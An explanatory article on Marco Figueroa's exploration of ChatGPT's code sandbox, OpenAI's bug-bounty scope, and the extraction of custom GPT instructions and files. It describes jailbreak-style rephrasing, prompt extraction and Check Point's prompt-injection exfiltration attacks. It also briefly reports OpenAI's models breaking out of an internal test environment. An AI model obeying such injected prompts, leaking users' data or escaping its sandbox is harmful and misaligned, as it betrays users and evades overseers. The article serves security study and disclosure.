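# Marco Figueroa on ChatGPT's code sandbox and the limits of "intended behavior"

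## ChatGPT's code sandbox, bug bounties and Figueroa's work at 0DIN

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can run code as well as write it. The code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. The company has also marketed this feature as Code Interpreter and Advanced Data Analysis. In November 2024 Marco Figueroa published *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell*, an account of how much of the sandbox an ordinary user can see and use. At Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, he managed a program that pays for reports of flaws in AI models.

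In May of that year, Figueroa asked ChatGPT for help with some Python code and got a "directory not found" error. A real computer gives that error when a folder is missing, so he looked for the computer behind ChatGPT and was soon listing, uploading, moving and running files on it. He also got a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured and may share with others, to reveal its configuration. When he went to claim a reward from OpenAI, he saw a figure of $20,000, but then read that the company's rules put code run inside the sandbox out of scope, so OpenAI pays nothing for reports of it.

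OpenAI treats such things as intended behavior, meaning that it designed the product to do them and doesn't consider them flaws. How reasonable that is depends a good deal on how the sandbox works.

### How ChatGPT runs code

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is an unreliable way to do arithmetic. Instead, the model can write a short program, have a computer run it, and put the exact result in its answer. It can analyze data the same way. If a user uploads a file of sales figures and asks which products sell best, the model can write a program that produces a table or graph.

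In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, listed the programs running in ChatGPT's code sandbox and deduced the rest of its design from what they do. He ran his tests from inside the sandbox in 2024. His account is a reconstruction, so details may have been wrong or may have changed since, but the outline is clear enough.

OpenAI's system starts a container only when a conversation calls for code or the user uploads a file. The container is a packaged Linux environment with its own files and processes, separated from the host machine and from other users. It runs Debian 12, a common version of Linux, and OpenAI manages it with Kubernetes, a widely used system for running large numbers of containers.

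The user then types a request in ordinary language, and the model turns it into Python. One of OpenAI's servers sends the Python to a small web server inside the container, which passes it to a Jupyter kernel. The kernel is a program that runs code piece by piece and keeps the results between pieces. The output returns by the same route and appears in the chat. Files also use this channel. Uploads go to a folder in the container, and the user can download files that the code writes.

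Users can run commands in the container only through the model, so Figueroa had to find a plain English request that would get ChatGPT to run a command instead of explaining it.

Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, the longer version of the Trend Micro study, also describes the container's restrictions. Code in the container cannot reach the internet. It runs under an account with limited rights, while the files of the web server that carries code in and out belong to the administrator's account. Park considers this separation a useful but partial barrier. A user's session can last several hours, and when it ends, the system resets the container and stops anything still running there.

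ChatGPT could also run Python through Canvas, a separate workspace for writing and coding. Canvas ran the code in the user's browser, as a single process with a file system that exists only in memory. Figueroa's account concerns the container, which is more tempting to a security researcher because it is a full operating system running on OpenAI's machines.

### Refusals, the container and the isolation around it

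Three different things stand between a user and trouble here, and much confusion about the episode comes from running them together.

One protection is that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse certain requests. A prompt that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. Many services also filter both prompts and answers. In an interview published by Pivot Point Security (2026), Figueroa described getting past such defenses as "almost like social engineering on a technical level", with the attacker rephrasing until something works. This kind of protection is probabilistic, since a request that fails in one wording may succeed in another.

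Inside the container, ordinary Linux permissions determine which accounts can read, change or run each file, and unlike ChatGPT's refusals, they don't depend on how a request is worded. If ChatGPT refuses to list a folder but lists it when the user rewords the request, the user has only got past the refusal, because the account running the code already had permission to list the folder.

The isolation around the container keeps its code away from the host machine, OpenAI's other systems and other people's containers. Figueroa calls the arrangement "a container within a container". Running code or reading data beyond that boundary, on the host or in another user's environment, is a sandbox escape. Under its sandbox rules, OpenAI rewards only escapes.

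These protections can fail separately. A jailbreak may leave the isolation intact, and an escape might not need a jailbreak if the code that performs it doesn't trigger a refusal. So a refusal is poor evidence that a file is protected, and successfully listing files is poor evidence that any protection has failed.

It matters more whose data is within reach. Park thinks attackers seldom want the contents of the sandbox for their own sake, since they include nothing sensitive, and instead target the user's conversations, stored memories and uploaded documents. Custom GPTs complicate this because strangers chat with a GPT that contains the builder's material. The builder writes its instructions, the text that tells it how to behave (Figueroa and the press also call this the "playbook"), and may upload knowledge files, which are documents for it to draw on. A builder who wrongly believed that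 the files were private could therefore lose something without any sandbox escape.

The term "prompt injection" also needs care, because Figueroa uses it in an unusual way in his title. It usually means text from a third party that makes a model act against its user, such as an instruction hidden in a document that the user uploads in good faith. Park calls this indirect prompt injection and bases his account of the threat on it. The attacker's words reach the victim's model without the attacker ever touching the victim's account. Figueroa applies the term to prompts he typed into his own session, so the author of the prompt and the user are the same person, and it is hard to say whom the model has been turned against. A shell is a program for giving an operating system commands, so "prompt injecting your way to shell" amounts to asking for a command line on a computer that OpenAI had provided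 for running code, which is much less alarming than the title suggests.

### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty program pays outsiders for reporting security flaws that fall within published rules. The company running it gets its product tested by people it does not employ, and those who find flaws have a legitimate way to be paid for them. The longest-running program is Firefox's, which grew out of one at Netscape and has paid researchers for more than two decades, according to Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026).

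A bug bounty program's rules set its scope, which is the list of products and kinds of flaw that the company will pay for. They grade findings by severity, roughly the damage an attacker could do, and higher grades earn larger rewards. The rules also cover disclosure, meaning who may publish the details and when.

OpenAI started its program on April 11, 2023, through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for many clients. OpenAI (2023) offered from $200 for low-severity findings to $20,000 for "exceptional discoveries". Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, reported the next day that more than 500 people had signed up and that Bugcrowd already listed 14 flaws, with an average payment of $1,287.50. Most rewards fell between $200 and $300, and one reached $6,500. The $20,000 maximum caught Figueroa's eye a year later, but the early payments gave reason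 to expect far less.

At the launch, OpenAI wanted reports on areas such as logins, access rights, payments and its programming interfaces. It excluded reports of incorrect or malicious content, which is most of what a jailbreak produces. Participants had to keep the details of a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorized their release. The overview was about 2,500 words long, and OpenAI put a warning in capitals above some paragraphs telling people to stop and read them. Figueroa says he noticed the money before he noticed the exclusion.

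In those launch rules, OpenAI promised credit to people who reported a "unique vulnerability that leads to a code or configuration change". By that test, a finding counts only if the company changes something because of it, so behavior the company means to keep can never qualify, however much it surprises whoever finds it.

Companies have a sound practical reason to keep the scope of a bug bounty narrow. Someone has to read each report, and a company that invites the public to run code would be foolish to pay for reports that merely show code running. But scope only defines which reports the company will pay for, and a researcher would be wrong to read "out of scope" as "safe", because out-of-scope behavior can still do harm.

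### Figueroa and the market for model flaws

Figueroa's background is in conventional security work. He told Pivot Point Security that he had worked at the National Security Agency, McAfee and Intel, where he hunted for intruders across more than 800,000 machines and then spent two and a half years on a team looking for flaws in the BIOS, the code that starts a computer. He then worked at two smaller security companies, SentinelOne and BreachQuest, before joining Mozilla.

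He dates his interest in language models to the first weeks of ChatGPT. In The Hacker's Cache's *AI Is Already Replacing Cybersecurity Jobs*, a podcast interview, he recalls giving it some 200 lines of code containing a flaw he knew from his Intel days and watching it find the flaw at once, when it had taken him a year just to understand the surrounding system. (In the version he gave Pivot Point Security there are a thousand lines and it took him two years, so the numbers are best not leaned on.)

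Figueroa's title varies by source. Cyber Security Today's *Mozilla's GenAI Bug Bounty And Education Program* (2024), a podcast episode released five days before the write-up, introduced him as the bounty's program manager. 0DIN's staff page lists him as technical product manager. In the Pivot Point Security interview, which came out in April 2026 but seems to date from some months earlier, he called himself the program's owner.

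The program is 0DIN, short for 0Day Investigative Network; a "zero-day" is a flaw that the vendor does not yet know about. Mozilla still owns it, according to the terms 0DIN updated on October 2, 2026. OpenAI's bounty pays for flaws in OpenAI's own products, while 0DIN pays for flaws in other companies' models, including those of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Mozilla says in *Keeping GenAI technologies secure is a shared responsibility* that it does this because the job is too large and complex for a single organization.

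0DIN pays between $500 and $15,000 for a flaw. It recommends that researchers first send a short summary, and it replies within three business days to say whether the flaw is in scope and how much it might pay. Such a reply would have spared Figueroa his disappointment at Bugcrowd. The researcher then sends full details, 0DIN checks them for about two weeks, and the two sides sign a contract. 0DIN pays within 30 days of the contract and then tries to notify the vendor. If the flaw is in an application built on a model, a vendor that responds has up to 120 days to fix it before 0DIN publishes. If the flaw is in a model itself, 0DIN sets no fixed date and publishes once it judges that the flaw no longer matters much for mainstream models.

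Almost any adult can sell to 0DIN, except people with business ties to Mozilla or the vendor concerned and people under American sanctions. Figueroa says the team expected PhDs and skilled hackers, but the first submissions came from musicians, teachers and artists. This fits his remark about social engineering, since getting past a refusal takes skill with wording, which people outside computer science can also have.

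Mozilla passes these reports on to vendors and also uses them in its own products. 0DIN sells a scanner that tries known attacks on a customer's chatbot, a feed of new attacks for companies that do their own testing, and tools for detecting attacks as they arrive. In *Mozilla protected your data; now we protect your LLM*, McBride announced SusFactor, the first of a line of defensive products. SusFactor is a model that scores each incoming prompt from 0 (benign) to 1 (probably malicious). Every bounty submission goes into the feed, which 0DIN uses to train SusFactor.

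0DIN has a stake in what counts as a "flaw", because the more behaviors count, the more attacks it has to sell. But a loose definition would also make its data less useful. If 0DIN counted a request to list the files in a sandbox as an attack, a filter trained on its data would tend to block people who were using the sandbox as OpenAI intended, and customers would notice. McBride writes that customers want help shipping products safely, not a list of ways to break their model. The definition also has to change as the products do. Hall (2026), in *The Rise of Agentic App Violations*, argues on 0DIN's own site that AI security now has to examine what a system does, such as changing files or triggering transactions, as well as the text it produces.

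Figueroa did not argue for a wider definition in his write-up. He first thought the exposure of a custom GPT's configuration was a bug, but he came to accept OpenAI's view that it was a feature. His concession is somewhat persuasive because his job is buying flaws. It would be more persuasive if 0DIN did not also need the vendors' goodwill. By Figueroa's account, 0DIN publishes no write-up of a vulnerability until the company behind the model has consented in writing.

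## What Figueroa did in the container and with custom GPTs

Figueroa explored the container first and turned to custom GPTs afterwards.

### From the error message to the shared chat

The "directory not found" error of May 2024 suggested that ChatGPT had run Figueroa's code as well as rewriting it, but it was weak evidence. Language models train on forums and manuals that contain many error messages, so a model can write one without running anything. Even a genuine error shows only that some program looked for a folder and didn't find it.

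He then wanted to see which folders did exist. He considered using a Python script but instead asked in plain English for a list of the files. According to Dark Reading's *ChatGPT Exposes Its Instructions, Knowledge & OS Files*, ChatGPT returned folders such as "bin", "dev" and "tmp", which are on nearly every Linux machine. If the list was real, ChatGPT had turned his request into a command and run it. This didn't bypass any protection, since every account on a normal Linux machine can read the top-level folder.

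Figueroa spent hours on a folder named ".openai_internal". He calls it a "backstage pass" but writes little about its contents. *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* (2024), a blog post from five months earlier, describes them in more detail. The blogger found the same folder, which contained the small web server through which OpenAI's system sends code into the container. ChatGPT provided the server's source code on request, including a main file of about 650 lines. In the code, the blogger saw one thing that might be a bug "if you squint", but no vulnerabilities.

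So users could read some of OpenAI's code, which might help an attacker find a weakness. Neither explorer reported finding passwords or other people's data there. The blogger thought the server's files would be easy to modify, but attempts to make a modified version take effect only reset the container. Park, who also tested in 2024, found that the files belonged to the administrator's account, so OpenAI may have tightened the permissions in between. The folder was also less secret than Figueroa makes it sound, since OpenAI told users in a README file in the sandbox that "it's expected that you can see and modify files on this system".

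Figueroa next dragged a Python file into the chat and asked ChatGPT to add it to the upload folder. ChatGPT confirmed that it had, but attachments go to that folder anyway. When he asked it to run the file, it answered "Hello, World!". This is weak evidence that the code ran, because a model could predict that output by reading the program. Figueroa adds that he ran very complex scripts, but he doesn't show them. The blogger had already done a more convincing test by uploading a compiled program, which ran the first time. A model could hardly work out that program's output by reading it. The programmer Simon Willison had described running uploaded programs even earlier, in *Expanding ChatGPT Code Interpreter with Python packages, Deno and Lua*, when the feature was still an early test version.

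He then had ChatGPT move the script from the upload folder to the home folder of the account that runs the code. A new listing showed the script there, beside two standard settings files. The account could therefore write in its own home folder, as accounts on Linux normally can. This step didn't test whether it could write in the administrator's folders.

The move does show why ChatGPT's account of its limits is unreliable. In 2023 ChatGPT told users that it could not write outside the upload folder, then did so when they insisted. It had presented OpenAI's guidance on how to work as a technical limit of the machine. According to *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, someone who had worked on the feature said that OpenAI had given the model this rule to make ordinary use go more smoothly.

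Toulas (2024), in *ChatGPT allows access to underlying sandbox OS, “playbook” data*, reported Figueroa's findings for the security news site BleepingComputer, which also ran its own tests. BleepingComputer uploaded a script that searched the whole sandbox for text files, and the script worked. But the sandbox denied access to /root, the administrator's home folder, and to /etc/shadow, the file where Linux stores scrambled passwords. Ordinary accounts can't open these on a normal Linux machine either, so the permissions seem to have been working.

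Everything that Figueroa and BleepingComputer did stayed inside the sandbox, which BleepingComputer concluded "appears properly isolated". However, a search for text files doesn't try to get out, and Figueroa said that legal concerns had kept him from uploading scripts that would. Their results are consistent with strong isolation, but also with a flaw that neither of them had tried to exploit.

BleepingComputer also doubted that OpenAI meant to allow so much, because users who moved files around might corrupt the sandbox. This seems a minor worry, since any damage affects only the user's own session and disappears when the container resets.

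In the last step, Figueroa shared a chat and found that a second account could access a file stored in the first account's session. This could cause harm even without a break-in, because someone who shares a conversation about a spreadsheet may not expect to share the spreadsheet too. The recipient still needed the link, and Figueroa doesn't explain how the file reached the second account. OpenAI may have copied it into a new container, which would have kept the two users separate, or both accounts may have been using the same storage, which would put the isolation between users in doubt. He could have found out by changing the file from one account and looking at it from the other, but he doesn't report doing so. The blogger tried something similar with two chats in a single account, and a file written in one did not appear in the other, although an earlier bug had allowed this.

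### Whether ChatGPT could have invented the output

Some readers of the write-up asked how Figueroa knew that any of this was real. A language model can make up a believable list of Linux files without access to a computer. In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked custom GPTs to list their knowledge files and compared the answers with the true names, which they got from data OpenAI's servers send to the user's browser. Accuracy was 84% for GPTs that could run code and 65% for those that could not. Some GPTs left files out, and others named files that did not exist.

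Figueroa replied that 0DIN has to rule out hallucinations because it pays for flaws. He tested for them by entering the same prompt from a different account. If at least half of the answer was the same, he said, it was not a hallucination.

Getting the same directory listing from two accounts would not prove that the listing is real. Nearly every Linux system has the same top-level folders, and a model has seen them listed many times, so it could invent the same listing for both accounts. Two real containers may also hold different files, so a mismatch would not prove that the listings were invented.

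Agreement is stronger evidence when the answer is long or unusual. The blogger and Figueroa both found ".openai_internal", which is not a standard Linux name, in the same place months apart. ChatGPT also lets users open the code it ran and see the output, which is better evidence than the model's summary of the result.

A user who wants something close to proof can use a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. Suppose the user creates a one-megabyte file of random data on a laptop and computes its hash there with SHA-256, a standard hash function that returns 64 characters. The user then uploads the file to ChatGPT without revealing the hash and asks it to compute the hash by running code.

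If the two strings match, a program has read the file and done the calculation. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, or roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so a lucky guess is out of the question. The model can't have memorized the answer either, because the file is new. (A file containing only "Hello, World!" would be a bad choice, since the hashes of such familiar phrases are all over the web.)

A match would prove that ChatGPT ran code on that occasion, but not that a directory listing in another reply was genuine. To test that, the user could ask for the hash of one of the system's own files and compare it with the hash of the same version of the file on another Debian machine. Figueroa's listings were very probably real, given everything else known about the sandbox, but neither "Hello, World!" nor his two-account test was a good way to show it.

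### "Prompt injection" and "shell"

Figueroa's term "prompt injection" suits the custom GPTs somewhat better than the container, where his prompts had no victim. A user who extracts a builder's files is at least acting against someone. *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for prompts that make a custom GPT do things its builder did not intend, which is still broader than the usual meaning.

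"Shell" is accurate in a narrow sense. Figueroa could run commands, and the process list in *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system* shows a shell carrying one out. But he had no command line of his own, since the model translated each request into Python. Security researchers who say they "got a shell" also usually mean on a machine whose owner didn't want them to have one. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, reported in January that ChatGPT could now run commands in Bash, a standard Linux shell, without going through Python.

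### How custom GPTs give up their instructions

A custom GPT's instructions leak by a different route, which doesn't involve the container at all. Each time a user sends a message, OpenAI's system puts the builder's instructions in front of it and gives the model both. Wei and Xue (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, write this as

r = f(p ⊕ q)

where p is the instructions, q is the user's message, ⊕ means joining the two texts, f is the model and r is its reply. The model needs p in order to follow it, and it can repeat p just as it can repeat anything else in its input. A builder can add a sentence telling the GPT to keep its instructions secret, but that sentence is just more text in p, and the model may or may not obey it.

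Figueroa demonstrated this on 0DIN's own GPT, whose instructions covered topics such as recognizing vulnerabilities and allocating rewards. He therefore didn't expose any outsider's work, but a test of one in-house GPT can't show how common the problem is.

A year earlier, Yu and colleagues had tried to extract the instructions from 216 custom GPTs, 16 of them made by OpenAI, with up to three attempts at each. They succeeded with 210, or 97.2%. The six failures were all among the 96 GPTs without Code Interpreter.

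Wei and Xue later tested 10,000 custom GPTs and obtained the instructions of 98.8%. Simple requests were enough for about 95%. Of the 2,157 GPTs whose builders had included some defense, 77.5% still revealed their instructions in response to simple requests. Longer defenses tended to work better, especially those with examples of requests to refuse.

Wei and Xue also had to show that the extracted instructions were real. They asked 500 of the GPTs for their instructions three times, in different words, and about 80% of the results were more than 90% alike on three measures of similarity. Figueroa used a similar test, but it is much more persuasive here because a model is unlikely to invent the same long, specific text three times. They also used the extracted instructions to build copies of some of the better-defended GPTs, then asked each copy and its original the same questions. The copy's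 answers differed from the original's about as much as two answers from the original differed from each other.

### Knowledge files

Knowledge files sit on a disk instead of in the model's input. Figueroa describes a GPT's "knowledge" as the configuration that defines how it is "taught" to think, which confuses the files with the instructions. This may be one of the "technical inaccuracies" that OpenAI told Dark Reading were in Figueroa's research, though OpenAI didn't specify any in that statement.

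If a custom GPT's builder has switched on Code Interpreter, OpenAI's system places the knowledge files in the container, where code can read them. Figueroa asked 0DIN's GPT to zip its files and downloaded them. This gives the user the original documents, including their formatting and any pages the GPT would not have quoted.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported this problem within days of the launch of custom GPTs. The salary website Levels.fyi had uploaded a spreadsheet of pay at technology companies so that its GPT could draw graphs, and users could get the spreadsheet by asking for it. By November 14, 2023, exactly a year before Figueroa's write-up, OpenAI was showing builders a warning when they uploaded a file.

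Figueroa's main concern was company data. He told Dark Reading that people had put their organizations' information into custom GPTs believing outsiders couldn't get it, and that "it's not explicitly clear that your data potentially could be accessed". OpenAI responded by citing its advice to builders, "Don't include information you do not want the user to know", and its upload warning, which includes "Files can be downloaded when Code Interpreter is enabled."

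That is very explicit, so Figueroa is wrong about what OpenAI told builders, though he is right that many of them uploaded such material anyway. Shen and colleagues reviewed 566 PDFs they had extracted and found that 163 (28.8%) carried explicit copyright notices forbidding copying. These included internal documents from a listed company worth about $400 million and training materials for certification exams that cost more than $2,000.

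To measure the effect of Code Interpreter, Shen and colleagues also tried to download the original knowledge files from 450 randomly chosen custom GPTs. They succeeded with 284 of the 296 that had Code Interpreter on (95.95%) and with none of the 154 that had it off. From this they estimated that nearly 80,000 GPTs were exposed. Of the 12 failures with Code Interpreter on, six came from technical errors and only six from builders' instructions to refuse.

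OpenAI had tried to stop these downloads. When an ordinary user clicked a link to a knowledge file, they got a "File not found" error, while the GPT's builder could download it. Shen and colleagues found that a slightly different request bypassed the block and reported this to OpenAI, which acknowledged the report. Although OpenAI's warning told builders to expect that any user could get the files, the block suggests that OpenAI did not want this.

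Yu and colleagues had got files from all 24 GPTs they tried, including ten without Code Interpreter, which seems to contradict the zero leaks that Shen and colleagues found. But Shen and colleagues were counting downloads of the original file, whereas Yu and colleagues counted a document as leaked if the GPT recited its text in the chat, which a GPT may still do when it can't run code.

In an online discussion of Figueroa's write-up, one commenter thought little in it was a security vulnerability but made an exception for these downloads. Willison very probably wrote the comment, since it mentions running JavaScript in the sandbox with Deno, a technique he had published. The commenter proposed letting builders choose, for each file, whether the GPT could search it for relevant passages, open it in Code Interpreter, or do both. A search-only file would never reach the container, so it couldn't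 be zipped for download.

This sensible proposal would have protected a handbook or a textbook from being copied whole, but it would not have kept the text private. Shen and colleagues found that when a GPT searched its files, OpenAI's servers often sent the full text to the user's browser, where anyone who inspected the traffic could read it. This affected 55.3% of the knowledge files in the GPTs they tested. The proposal also would not have helped Levels.fyi, whose GPT needed the spreadsheet in the container to draw its graphs. The safest option for builders was not to upload confidential files.

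Custom GPTs could also expose users' data to builders. *ChatGPT*, a post on the security blog Embrace the Red, described a time when all the custom GPTs a person used shared one container. Someone who uploaded their financial records in one conversation and then opened a stranger's GPT would have given that GPT access to the records.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create new ones, and OpenAI's *Troubleshooting GPTs* gives the standard retirement date as December 11, 2026, with some workspaces keeping theirs until February 2027. Existing GPTs work until then, and builders can attach up to 20 files to each, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*.

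OpenAI wants builders to move to plugins. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* describes these as packages that people can share and install, and that can contain instructions and resources for the model. A plugin's instructions must still reach the model to have any effect, so builders would be unwise to treat them as secret. How well plugins protect files is less clear, because extraction rates have so far been measured only for custom GPTs.

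## OpenAI's rule that only an escape counts, and how it has held up

OpenAI would have paid Figueroa for escaping the sandbox, but it doesn't pay for exploring inside it. Willison quoted the rule in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* on November 14, 2024, the day Figueroa's write-up appeared. Running code in the Python sandbox is out of scope, and OpenAI notes that this "is an intended product feature". Anyone who claims to have run code outside the sandbox must include the output of a standard Linux command that prints system details.

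OpenAI also lists signs that a researcher is still inside the sandbox. The command prints a Linux kernel version from 2016, the user name is "sandbox", and no other user is running anything. A researcher who sees these signs can drop the report, and OpenAI's staff can quickly reject a report that shows them. Willison found the description "significantly more useful" than OpenAI's official documentation of the feature.

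### The 2016 kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs have to go through it to open files, start other programs or use the network. The kernel's January 2016 date is almost certainly fictional. A kernel that old would be alarming on a machine that runs strangers' code in late 2024, because it would lack almost nine years of security fixes.

The version text in OpenAI's example includes "Sun Jan 10 15:06:54 PST 2016". The same date and time appear as a fixed value in the source code of gVisor, an open-source program that intercepts and handles a container's requests to the kernel, so that code in the container doesn't deal with the host's kernel directly. Its developers call it "an application kernel", meaning that it does a kernel's work while running as an ordinary program. Any program that requests the kernel version from gVisor gets the same made-up date.

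The version number in OpenAI's example, 4.4.0, fits too. In *Update kernel version reported by uname -r* (2024), posted ten days before Figueroa's write-up, the developer thundergolfer noted that gVisor had reported its version as 4.4.0 for more than five years. One of thundergolfer's users had mistaken it for a real kernel from 2016. The two exact matches make it very likely that OpenAI used gVisor, although the rule doesn't name it.

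gVisor's developers have since raised the number to 4.19.0 and added "gvisor" to it, because some modern software refuses to load on a kernel that looks too old. They kept the date. A researcher who relied on the version number could therefore mistake an update for an escape, while the date would still work.

The markers are useful because code that escaped gVisor onto the host would run on the real kernel. The command would then print a real version and probably a recent date, and the machine would have other accounts and programs on it. Such output is good evidence of an escape, but OpenAI would still have to check it, since anyone can type a false version into a report.

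The opposite inference is much weaker. gVisor gives the same date on every machine. If someone ran code in another ChatGPT user's container, the date and user name would be the same as in their own, and only the container's name would differ. The other user would have good reason to call that an escape, but the markers would suggest that nothing had happened. A program can also stay in its own container and send a file somewhere else, which the markers wouldn't reveal because they only show where code runs.

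### The same argument in 2023

OpenAI took this position before Figueroa became interested in it. In May 2023, someone with little background in security spent about 20 hours testing an early version of the sandbox, then described the results on an online forum. ChatGPT had claimed to follow certain rules, such as not running system commands and reading files only in the upload folder. The tester got it to break six of them and considered several of the results vulnerabilities.

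A commenter who claimed to have worked on the feature disagreed. The commenter wrote that OpenAI had never intended the model or the Python interpreter to be a security boundary, and that nothing in the sandbox was private or sensitive, not even the code that operated the service. According to the commenter, some restrictions kept users from breaking their own machine, while others, such as blocking internet access from the sandbox, protected other people.

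It's hard to check whether the commenter had worked on the feature, but the explanation agrees with OpenAI's README file in the sandbox and with the later bounty rule. Another participant had already reported a similar finding to the bug bounty and was told it was not a bug.

The commenter compared the sandbox to a virtual machine rented from Amazon Web Services. A customer expects to list the machine's files and run any program on it. Amazon's job is to keep that customer away from the underlying hardware and from other customers. Nobody would expect a reward from Amazon for running a command on a machine they were paying for.

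Several readers of Figueroa's write-up made similar comparisons a year and a half later. The comparisons are a good answer to his claim that in any other software environment such access "would raise a red flag for security", because services that exist to run customers' code routinely give this access. The design is also sensible, because there are endless ways to write a harmful program and a model can't reliably recognize them all. A company that lets people run any Python they like is safest if it assumes they control the whole container and puts its defenses outside it.

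The comparison to a rented machine works less well when other people are involved. A renter decides what to run, but in ChatGPT the model writes the commands, and it may be acting on text that the user didn't write or didn't understand. A custom GPT can also put its builder's files and a user's files in the same container, which is more like two strangers sharing a rented machine.

A design described in the 2023 discussion later became unsafe in this way. The tester had found that a file saved in one conversation could turn up in another. The commenter explained that OpenAI gave each user a single sandbox, so the user's conversations shared a disk, and thought this was surprising but harmless. That was reasonable while every conversation belonged to the same person. Once OpenAI launched custom GPTs six months later, the shared disk became the flaw that Embrace the Red described, which OpenAI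 fixed in May 2024. A malicious GPT could reach the user's files without escaping from the container, because OpenAI ran it in the same sandbox.

### Figueroa's two opinions

Figueroa seems to have held two opinions of the sandbox at once. In his write-up he called it "not a security flaw". But he told Dark Reading, "I think this is a pure design flaw", and complained that his findings were "not documented features". He called it a design flaw again in the online discussion of the write-up, where he added that he had published as much as the lawyers allowed and that there would be no second part.

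The two opinions are partly compatible. A product can work as its maker intended and still be badly designed, so Figueroa could accept that OpenAI owed him no reward and still think it gave users too much access. Legal advice may also explain why the write-up is milder than the interview. But readers can't give much weight to findings he didn't publish, and nothing he published shows code running outside the sandbox.

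Figueroa's criticism of the documentation is fair. OpenAI had described the sandbox in a README file and in its bounty rules, but an ordinary user would be unlikely to look in either place. Poor documentation can lead people to misjudge what is safe to upload. But it doesn't give an attacker any extra access, so it is a weak basis for calling the design a flaw.

OpenAI's replies were not entirely consistent either. It told Dark Reading, in the statement that mentioned "technical inaccuracies", that none of this was a vulnerability or even unexpected, but a spokesperson told BleepingComputer that the company was looking into the issues. BleepingComputer also reported that Figueroa had submitted five flaws, that OpenAI had shown interest in only one, and that it had offered no plans to restrict access further. The article didn't say which flaw interested OpenAI. It was probably the shared chat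 that let a second account open a file, since that was the only finding in which data passed between users, but this is a guess.

Figueroa also writes that OpenAI lets users extract a custom GPT's instructions because it wants to encourage "transparency and adaptability". The passage of OpenAI's rule that Willison copied is about running code and doesn't mention transparency, instructions or knowledge files.

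OpenAI's attempt to block downloads of knowledge files doesn't fit that motive either. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI chose not to promise builders that their instructions would stay hidden because it couldn't reliably stop the model from repeating them.

### More access, and two leaks

Figueroa made a prediction that tests his view better than his choice of words does. He told Dark Reading it was "a matter of time until something happens", because the details ChatGPT revealed could help attackers find an unknown flaw and escape the sandbox. He said ChatGPT might also help them.

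OpenAI later gave users more access. The direct Bash commands that Willison reported in January 2026 worked even in free accounts. ChatGPT could also run code in JavaScript and nine other new languages, download files from the web into the container and install software packages. Listing a folder, which had surprised Figueroa, was now routine. When Willison asked ChatGPT to install "a fun package", it listed a folder's contents without being told to.

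That listing showed files belonging to accounts named "oai" and "root", so the user name "sandbox" may no longer be a reliable marker. Willison couldn't find any official documentation of the new abilities. Figueroa had complained about a similar lack of documentation.

Willison also tried to leak data through the download feature, because a web address can carry information to the site that receives it. He failed and thought the feature was probably safe, but he was curious whether it would withstand a more determined attack by a security researcher. There was another way out of the container at the time, unrelated to downloads.

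On March 30, the security company Check Point's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) disclosed a hidden route from the container to the internet. With one malicious prompt, an attacker could make a conversation leak the user's later messages, text from uploaded files and ChatGPT's own conclusions. The user saw no warning or request for approval. Victims might copy the prompt from a website that promised better results from ChatGPT, or open a custom GPT whose builder had put it in the instructions.

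The researchers demonstrated this with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results, described symptoms and received a medical assessment. The researchers' server also received the assessment and the patient's name. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. According to Check Point, the model assumed that the container could not send data out, so it didn't recognize the transfer. ChatGPT was also wrong about the limits of its sandbox in 2023, but that error only made it seem less capable than it was.

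The same route let an attacker send commands to the victim's container and read the results without anything appearing in the chat. This is much closer to what security researchers usually mean by getting a shell. Checking the markers would not have revealed the attack, because the commands ran inside the sandbox, where the kernel date would have looked normal. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

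On September 8, Check Point Research published a second finding, in which data passed between accounts. ChatGPT's containers could not contact one another, but they used the same internal service to install software packages. As TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explained, one account's container could leave information there for another's to read. An attacker could use this to pass a task to a victim's ChatGPT, which would carry it out with whatever access the victim had granted. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT fetched email from the victim's Gmail account and sent it to the attacker's session.

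The attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's chat. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways: a pasted prompt, a shared conversation and a custom GPT. After that, one ordinary message from the victim was enough. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only clue was a label beside ChatGPT's reply, which came too late to prevent the attacker's task from being read. OpenAI confirmed that it had retired the service, and the channel was already closed when Check Point finished its report.

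This attack required both persuading ChatGPT and exploiting a vulnerability, although TechRadar describes it as only persuasion. The attacker persuaded ChatGPT to take the email out of Gmail, then received it through a gap in the isolation between accounts. Both of Check Point's attacks were also prompt injection in the usual sense, unlike anything Figueroa did in the container.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of a different environment, which OpenAI used for internal tests. However, medianet reports that Check Point traces the breakout to the same shared service as the leak between accounts.

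### Whether visibility helped

Figueroa was right that serious flaws would turn up, but his forecast was hard to get wrong because it had no deadline and concerned a complicated product that changes every few months. His reasoning is more interesting. He expected attackers to find a flaw through the details visible inside the container.

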